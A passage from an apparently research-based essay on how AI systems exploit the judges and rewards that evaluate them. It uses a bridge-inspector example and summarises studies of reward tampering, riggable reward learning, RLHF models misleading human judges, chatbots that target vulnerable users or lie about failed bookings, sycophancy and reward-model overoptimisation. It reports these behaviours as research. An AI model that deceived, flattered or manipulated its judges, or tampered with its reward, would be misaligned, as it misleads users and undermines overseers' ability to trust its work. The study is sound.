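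The town can remove the incentive by cutting either arrow, so that the AI has no way to reach the inspector or his state no longer affects the score. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second option with a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The system may gain by making users more emotional, since their clicks are then easier to predict. The proposed redesign rewards it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so changing the real user's opinions doesn't affect the reward. But the model has to predict how the original user would respond. If its training data include clicks by users whom earlier posts had already changed, the reward will again depend on the system's influence.

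In the bridge example, this would mean training a model on the inspector's past marks and using it to score designs. The AI would gain nothing by lobbying the inspector, but it would now be searching for designs that the fixed model overrates.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) generalises the idea. Designers identify a "delicate state", such as a person's beliefs or moods, and build an objective that gives the agent no incentive to control it. Somebody still has to decide what belongs in that state. An engineer presumably wants the AI to affect some of the inspector's beliefs, such as his belief about how deep the piles are.

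Shortening the agent's planning horizon also removes some of its incentive to influence the judge. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which the agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which is based on where the action is likely to lead. Later rewards don't count, so the agent has no incentive to spend six months winning the overseer's trust to gain approval later. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action, whether or not the action deserves it.

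### Tampering with the reward and with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of tampering. An agent can interfere with the reward function, meaning the program that computes its score or the feedback that trains that program. It can also interfere with the information that the program receives, as a self-driving car would if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

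In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function's initial settings reward rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the settings. Two other squares let the agent change the settings itself. An agent that maximises its total future reward sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then pushes them all into the goal area.

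The proposed solution is to score plans by the current reward function. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the reward function's settings at that time. An ordinary agent choosing at time k adds up R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times, so it gains by changing later settings. The proposed agent instead adds up R(S_t; Θ_k), which scores every future state by the settings at time k. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs for machines that can rewrite their own code. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns it into a practical training algorithm.

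The proposal also requires a decision about how the agent plans, which greatly affects the result. If the agent takes into account that its later choices will follow whatever settings are then in force, it has a reason to protect the present settings, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow the present settings, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say that which method to use depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

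These results depend on assumptions that can easily fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Scoring by the present function would not stop an AI from forging the inspector's approval either. Suppose the function gives one point if the database shows an approval. A forged entry would earn that point, so the proposal removes the incentive to rewrite the function but not the incentive to falsify the database.

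For that second kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's suggestion that rewards depend on what the agent believes about the world. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. This increases a reward based on the camera image but need not increase one based on the agent's beliefs, because the agent can have the information that the diamonds are fake. The approach works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is really going.

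In the bridge example, suppose the town rewards the AI for believing that the inspector approved the design. An AI that forged the entry would get no reward, because it would know that he had rejected the design. But an AI that deceived him into approving would get the reward, because it would correctly believe that he had approved. To prevent this, the town would have to reward the belief that the bridge will stand, which again requires writing down the intended goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave open how to choose a good reward function.

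Some researchers argue that an ideal reward-maximiser would always tamper if it could. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a short proof. If one available action rewires the reward so that every later reward exceeds any possible genuine reward, no honest plan can match it, so the best policy is to take that action whenever it is feasible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the mere possibility of tampering later gives such an agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now. The reasoning is sound for an agent whose aim is the reward itself, but training on rewards may or may not produce such an agent. The proof also assumes that the rewiring is certain to last, but the town could correct a forged record and penalise the AI.

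### Rigging the choice of standard

An AI may also have to learn what counts as a good result, for instance by asking someone. If it is already working for reward while it learns, it can gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it learns.

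In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent they ask recommends. The child can expect 10 points if the banker standard applies and 1 point if the doctor standard applies. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child asks the mother. Asking was supposed to reveal the right career, but the child uses it to choose one.

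Now suppose that asking the mother costs a point under either standard.

| | Score by the banker standard | Score by the doctor standard | Standard that will apply | Score the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child still asks the mother, since 9 is more than 1. But that choice scores lower under both standards, 9 against 10 and 0 against 1. An agent that can rig its standard may thus act in a way that is worse by every standard under consideration. Similarly, the AI that picks an inspector might pay a fee or accept a longer delay to reach the one whose requirements are easiest to meet.

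Armstrong and colleagues found another fault when they trained simulated agents on a version of this problem. The agent could walk to money worth 10 under the banker standard or to a stethoscope worth 1 under the doctor standard, and it lost 0.1 for each step. Until it asked a parent, it gave each standard half weight. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own half-and-half measure, but −0.1 by the doctor standard. An AI that gets part credit for uninspected designs could similarly avoid submitting any design it expects the inspector to reject.

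Preventing the agent from shifting the average isn't enough. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides both which side it plays and which side it should try to make win. These are normally the same side, but before the toss the agent can arrange for them to be opposite sides. The chance that its goal will be a win for White is still one half, so the process is *unriggable*. But the agent now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

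The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The child's question meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either parent only reveals a fact.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward someone would have written if they had never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. In the bridge example, the AI would aim for the mark the inspector would have given the design if the AI had never contacted him.

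This is a good remedy for lobbying, but it has drawbacks. The AI has to predict a verdict that nobody will ever give. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that such an AI may also ignore a real correction if it would not have occurred in the imagined case. For example, the AI's unusual design might prompt the inspector to consult a specialist, who finds a genuine danger. The AI may ignore her finding because the imagined inspector, without that prompt, might never have called her.

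A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the paper, gives the example of a reward function that is fixed from the start and measures how much the human teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence which reward function applies, so the process meets Armstrong and colleagues' condition, yet the agent could score well by injecting the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. A fixed goal of "the inspector approves" has the same problem. The condition protects only the choice of standard, so the agent can still manipulate the person whose reactions the standard measures.

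### When influence pays

In a simple model, the AI either submits an honest design or tries to influence the inspector. An approval is worth 1 and a rejection 0. Let p(honest) and p(influence) be the chances of approval, d the chance that someone detects the influence, and c the penalty, measured in approvals. Influence pays when

p(influence) − d × c > p(honest)

Suppose influence raises the chance of approval from 0.80 to 0.95, and d is 0.1. With a penalty of 1, influence is worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which is more than the 0.80 from honesty. With a penalty of 2, influence is worth 0.75, which is less than honesty. The break-even penalty is the gain of 0.15 divided by d, or 1.5.

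| Chance of detection, d | Penalty above which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 150 |

Each time the chance of detection halves, the necessary penalty doubles, and if detection is impossible no penalty is enough. A more capable AI could increase the necessary penalty by raising p(influence) and lowering d. If these were 0.99 and 0.02, the break-even penalty would be 9.5.

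Raising the penalty is less effective if investigators sometimes accuse an honest AI. If they wrongly accuse honest submissions with probability f, an honest AI also loses f × c on average, so the penalty deters dishonesty only through the difference between d and f. With d at 0.1 and f at 0.05, the break-even penalty doubles from 1.5 to 3. If honest and dishonest submissions are equally likely to draw an accusation, no penalty, however large, deters dishonesty.

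The town can also raise p(honest). If it rises from 0.80 to 0.90, with the original figures for influence and detection, a penalty of just over 0.5 is enough. If it is only 0.20, perhaps because a sound bridge is barely possible at the site, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5. The temptation is therefore greatest on tasks that the AI is unlikely to complete honestly.

The model assumes that the AI keeps its approval even when someone catches it influencing the judge. If detection cancels the approval, and is equally likely whether or not the influence worked, the break-even penalty at d = 0.1 falls from 1.5 to 0.55. At d = 0.01 it falls only from 15 to about 14, so cancelling approvals hardly helps when detection is rare.

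For a system in training, the two sides of the inequality are average scores over many attempts, and training favours whichever is higher. A finished agent that plans relies on its own estimate of d, and a penalty deters it only if its goals give it a reason to avoid it.

### Manipulation and legitimate persuasion

The town would not want to rule out all influence on the inspector. If the AI has designed a sound bridge that uses a new kind of steel, somebody has to explain the steel to him, and the explanation will change what he believes.

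*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence.

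Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four ideas in definitions of manipulation: the system has an incentive to influence the person, it intends to, the influence is covert, and it does harm. They think covertness is probably necessary. They class influence that the person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not.

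On a workable definition, an AI manipulates a judge when its influence depends on the judge not knowing what it is doing or being unable to reason about it. The natural test is to tell the inspector everything the AI did and ask whether he still stands by his verdict.

Suppose a ground report lists twelve boreholes accurately but leaves out three others that hit silt. Every statement in it is true, so a ban on false statements would allow it. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone keeps a friend off a flight by describing real plane crashes. The report is manipulative because the inspector would withdraw his approval if he saw the other three results. But every report leaves something out, and one that included everything could be so long that the inspector missed the silt. To apply this test, someone has to know which omission mattered.

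Teaching the inspector new engineering normally passes the test, because he knows that he is learning, can check the material, and would stand by his conclusions. This is true even if the AI chose the lessons because they help its design, since an incentive alone doesn't make influence manipulative. Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that a tutoring system would then be manipulative for ordering exercises so that students learn more mathematics, even though students can ask for that. But lessons that cover the new steel's strength and omit its tendency to crack fail the test in the same way as the ground report.

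If the AI flatters the inspector and he gives the mark he would have given anyway, Akbulut and colleagues would still consider the process harmful, but not the outcome. A law based only on results would not cover that harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. The verdict is as reliable for the town as before, and the flattery is best described as an attempt at manipulation. Counting such attempts would not measure their effect, since Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

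The definition is hardest to apply when the AI changes what the inspector wants. Once its memos have made him prefer cheap bridges, he may stand by his approval after hearing the whole story, even though he would have objected a year earlier. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they would welcome, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. If the two answers conflict, someone still has to decide which takes priority.

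Influence can also be unintended, as with the robot hand that moved between the camera and the object. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, but there is no agreed way to measure this. A definition of manipulation that left out intent would include a single random action. One that required planning might exclude a habit that training had strengthened because it misled people.

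One approach they discuss is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts. The town could replace the inspector with one who always asks for the west-bank borehole data but rarely checks the steel. If the AI then supplied the borehole data and started leaving out the steel tests, the omissions would be hard to put down to chance. Knowing this would help predict how the AI would treat the next inspector. It would make no difference to the bridge already approved, because an accidental omission leaves the inspector just as misinformed as a deliberate one.

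## Experiments with human judges

Training an AI on human approval could make it better at its task, better at winning approval, or both. To tell these apart, researchers can use tasks where they know the right answer but the judge has to work it out, then compare how often the AI's answers are right with how often judges approve them.

The human verdicts can come from paid annotators, who rate answers to other people's questions, or from users, who rate answers to their own questions, often with one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A user may be hoping for a particular answer, and the conversation gives the model clues about who the user is. The inspector is closer to an annotator, but the engineer would be like a user if she rated the AI's design herself.

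### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. The first used QuALITY, a reading test. The model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

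For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could see the passage, the question and the model's argument. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

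The training rewards came from automated scoring, not from these judges. One reward model for the reading task imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. Another was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter their own prompts and pick the better of two answers. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that judges mostly wrote a few simple tests. This reward matched the judges' verdicts better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49. The correlation between two human judges was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

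| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The approval rates for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the change. With the first reward model, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. The judges were trying at least as hard after RLHF, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

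The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, or made up irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Its wrong programs had fewer separate, readable parts, so the judges relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, while the program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent but failed the judge's first test.

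When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. They therefore blamed the imperfect rewards. They also tried to catch the misleading programs with a detector based on a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

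### Faults in the training

The judges' verdicts are good evidence about these models, but it is less certain that ordinary RLHF would produce them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults when they examined the code to build on the work.

In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only part of the story, because the code kept about the first 480 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o rated them insufficient in 86 to 88 per cent of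 cases.

Under these conditions the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter for about 98 per cent of its answers, regardless of the question. In the town's case, training the AI this way would be like giving it one page of the site report and then rewarding it for confident prose.

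They repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. (Their appendix gives 36 and 70 per cent for the training run.) Training reward and accuracy now rose together, and the reward hacking disappeared.

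Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their control run doesn't support this. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return, so the older model or its prompting must have contributed. They also defined reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. The broader definition would also include cases where reward rises while accuracy stays at chance.

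They did not repeat the human study, so they could not tell whether the repaired model would still mislead people when it was wrong. They also did not retrain with the reading task's other reward model, though it had the same missing story, or on the programming task. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that judges found hard to read.

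Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately. They said that training software often shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They also said they had withheld the story from the reward model because real people with limited time cannot check a long article either. The point about limited time has some merit, but their own human judges had the passage for three minutes, while the reward model did not have it at all. Judges' limited time also does not justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer. Chandna and colleagues also note that the paper had mentioned neither choice, although it presented its training as standard practice.

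Both groups accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how much it affects models trained on annotators' verdicts in the ordinary way. The repaired run suggests the incentive may have little effect when the model can earn more approval by being right. The earlier inequality for when influencing the judge is worthwhile also suggests this, since the incentive to do so was greatest on tasks the AI was unlikely to complete honestly.

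### Training on users' ratings

Users give a model more to exploit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They started from a small Llama model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, the users rated it, and the training made well-rated replies more likely. They tried four situations:

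- *Therapy-style talk.* Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- *Booking.* The booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
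- *Politics.* The chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers saw the same pattern in larger models from another family, Google's Gemma.

Not everyone would give good ratings for encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers ran the therapy-style test again with only 2 per cent of users rating this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character. It encouraged only them to take drugs and gave everyone else sensible advice.

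A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 80 per cent of ordinary users and 30 per cent of vulnerable users give sensible advice a thumbs-up, while 10 per cent of ordinary users and 95 per cent of vulnerable users give encouragement a thumbs-up.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from all users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.7% |
| Advises everyone sensibly | 79.0% |
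| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.3% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, but encouraging only the vulnerable 2 per cent of users doesn't affect its ratings from the other 98 per cent. This targeting raises average satisfaction by only 1.3 points, so a developer watching that average would hardly notice it. General safety tests can miss it too. On public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the models trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

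Annotators are harder to target because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have in common. This protection weakens when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because they may reveal something about who they are.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data. Even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, which could have falsely reassured a developer.

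In the second, another language model removed harmful conversations from the chatbot's training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter was also a judge, and the behaviour that survived was the kind it tended to miss. In therapy-style talk and politics, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but training on the borderline cases it let through could still produce a harmful chatbot.

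No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their advice scenario was unrealistic. The experiments show what training does when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. That number matters less given the result for 2 per cent.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Most cases are much milder than encouraging drug use. *Sycophancy* means telling people what they already believe or want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences increases sycophancy.

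Suppose a prompt expresses a false belief, such as that silt is a good foundation for a bridge. Let x now be the model's answer, and let A(x) be 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. J(x) is the reward model's score. Optimisation pressure is k = 1/β, where β is again the weight of the standard RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model.

Ideal training of this kind multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k·J(x)) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The resulting change in the share of agreeing answers is

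Cov(A(x), e^(k·J(x))) / mean of e^(k·J(x))

Both the covariance and the mean refer to answers from the original model. The mean is always positive, so sycophancy on this prompt increases exactly when

Cov(A(x), e^(k·J(x))) > 0

In other words, e^(k·J) must be higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When k is small, this depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score. When k is large, a few very high scores can determine whether the condition holds.

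Two invented cases show the difference. In both, the original model agrees with the false belief 20 per cent of the time. In the first, every answer that agrees with the belief scores 1 and every answer that corrects it scores 0. In the second, answers that correct the belief always score 1, while nine in ten of those that agree score 0 and the rest score 4.

| Pressure, k | Share agreeing, first case | Share agreeing, second case |
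|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 19% |
| 1 | 40% | 37% |
| 2 | 65% | 91% |

In the second case, the reward model gives corrections a higher average score, 1 against 0.4, and light training makes the model slightly more honest. Heavier training makes the model less honest, because it favours the rare agreeing answer that scores 4. The trick designs that fooled the inspector caused the same kind of reversal.

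The scores themselves come from people's choices. Suppose a person compares an agreeing answer with a correcting one, and p is the probability that they prefer the agreeing one. Shapira and colleagues define the bias in the preferences as

B = mean of log(p / (1 − p))

over all such pairs. If the reward model can fit people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when B is positive.

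B can be negative even when most people prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 60 per cent of people prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99 per cent prefer the correction. The nine pairs contribute 0.36 to B and the tenth contributes −0.46, so B is negative and the reward model will favour corrections on average.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts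 where agreeing answers had the higher average score and reduced it on the others.

On most of these prompts the reward model favoured the truth, so RLHF doesn't make a model more sycophantic on every question. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no real training has.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might prefer an answer that agrees with the user. The answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows it is wrong, or the rater may hold the same false belief. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users do. They therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than those of independent annotators, but they have not tested this.

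They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing agreement. In the first invented case the penalty is 1 point, which exactly cancels the advantage. To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. A detector can also make mistakes, and the model could learn to exploit those too.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

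On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

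This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

The tests OpenAI used to approve a release did not include one for sycophancy, and the results of its other automatic tests looked good. Before the release, OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers inside the company said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that decision wrong.

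OpenAI had thus used users' approval to help train the model and then to help justify its release. If users tend to like flattery, both steps have the same bias, so the second can't correct the first. The expert testers, who were not rating answers to their own personal questions, did notice something wrong, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the users' ratings.

### How far conversation can move people

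In these cases, training made the systems more persuasive or agreeable as a by-product. An AI instructed to persuade can be considerably more effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including experts, in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Both the AI systems and the humans tried to persuade paid online participants.

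In the first three studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, before and after a conversation. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table gives the average movement towards the persuader's side, relative to people who chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
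| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group. In a fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

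Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' statements and found that inaccurate ones were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's statements that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up. The AI made an average of 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour, and a judge can't check many claims at that rate.

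When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters a lot for an election campaign but less for an inspection, because the inspector only has to stay convinced until he signs.

It is harder to say how far an AI could move the inspector. The participants gave opinions on policy, where there may be no agreed right answer, and they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. But even the better-informed participants were not professionals assessing a design in their own field, with the calculations in front of them and an approval to sign.

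## Experiments with model judges and automatic scorers

Measuring how the gap between approval and quality grows with optimisation pressure takes far more human verdicts than researchers can afford. A cheaper method is to use one model in place of human judges and train a second model to imitate the first model's verdicts.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the truth, and used this *gold* model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and recorded the gold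 model's scores for the language model's answers. The gold score corresponds to V(x), and the smaller model's score corresponds to J(x).

They applied optimisation pressure in two ways, through best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's. It is zero when nothing has changed, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

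Let D be the square root of the KL divergence and G the gain in gold score over the original model. The results fitted two curves:

- Best-of-n: G = D × (a − b × D)
- Reinforcement learning: G = D × (a − b × log D)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first and b how soon it turns down. The peak comes at D = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at D = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives these results:

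| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, D | Gain in gold score, G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The gold score peaks at about 150 answers, while the score from the smaller model keeps rising. Larger reward models had lower values of b, and a lower b postpones the peak. If b were 0.15 in this example, the peak would come at about 180,000 answers.

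Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and only then ran searches of up to 60,000. The formula predicted the results of these larger searches well. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors, which arise on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

More training data helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. It began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. The usual penalty on this distance worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their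 training settings.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment algorithms* train the language model directly on preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Penalising long answers did not fix the problem in that study and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law that includes how much preference data the reward model was trained on. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

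All of these results assume that the gold model is correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also think their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and they advise caution in extending the curves to models that could.

### Judges that reason before they score

Many LLM judges now write out their reasoning before scoring, which makes them more accurate on fixed sets of test answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether it also makes them safer to optimise against. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give the same scores.

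Some of these judges learned to produce the score directly. Others also learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning, and were then trained further with rewards for scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers then used each judge's scores as the reward for training language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold judge scored the resulting models on 1,000 prompts not used in their training.

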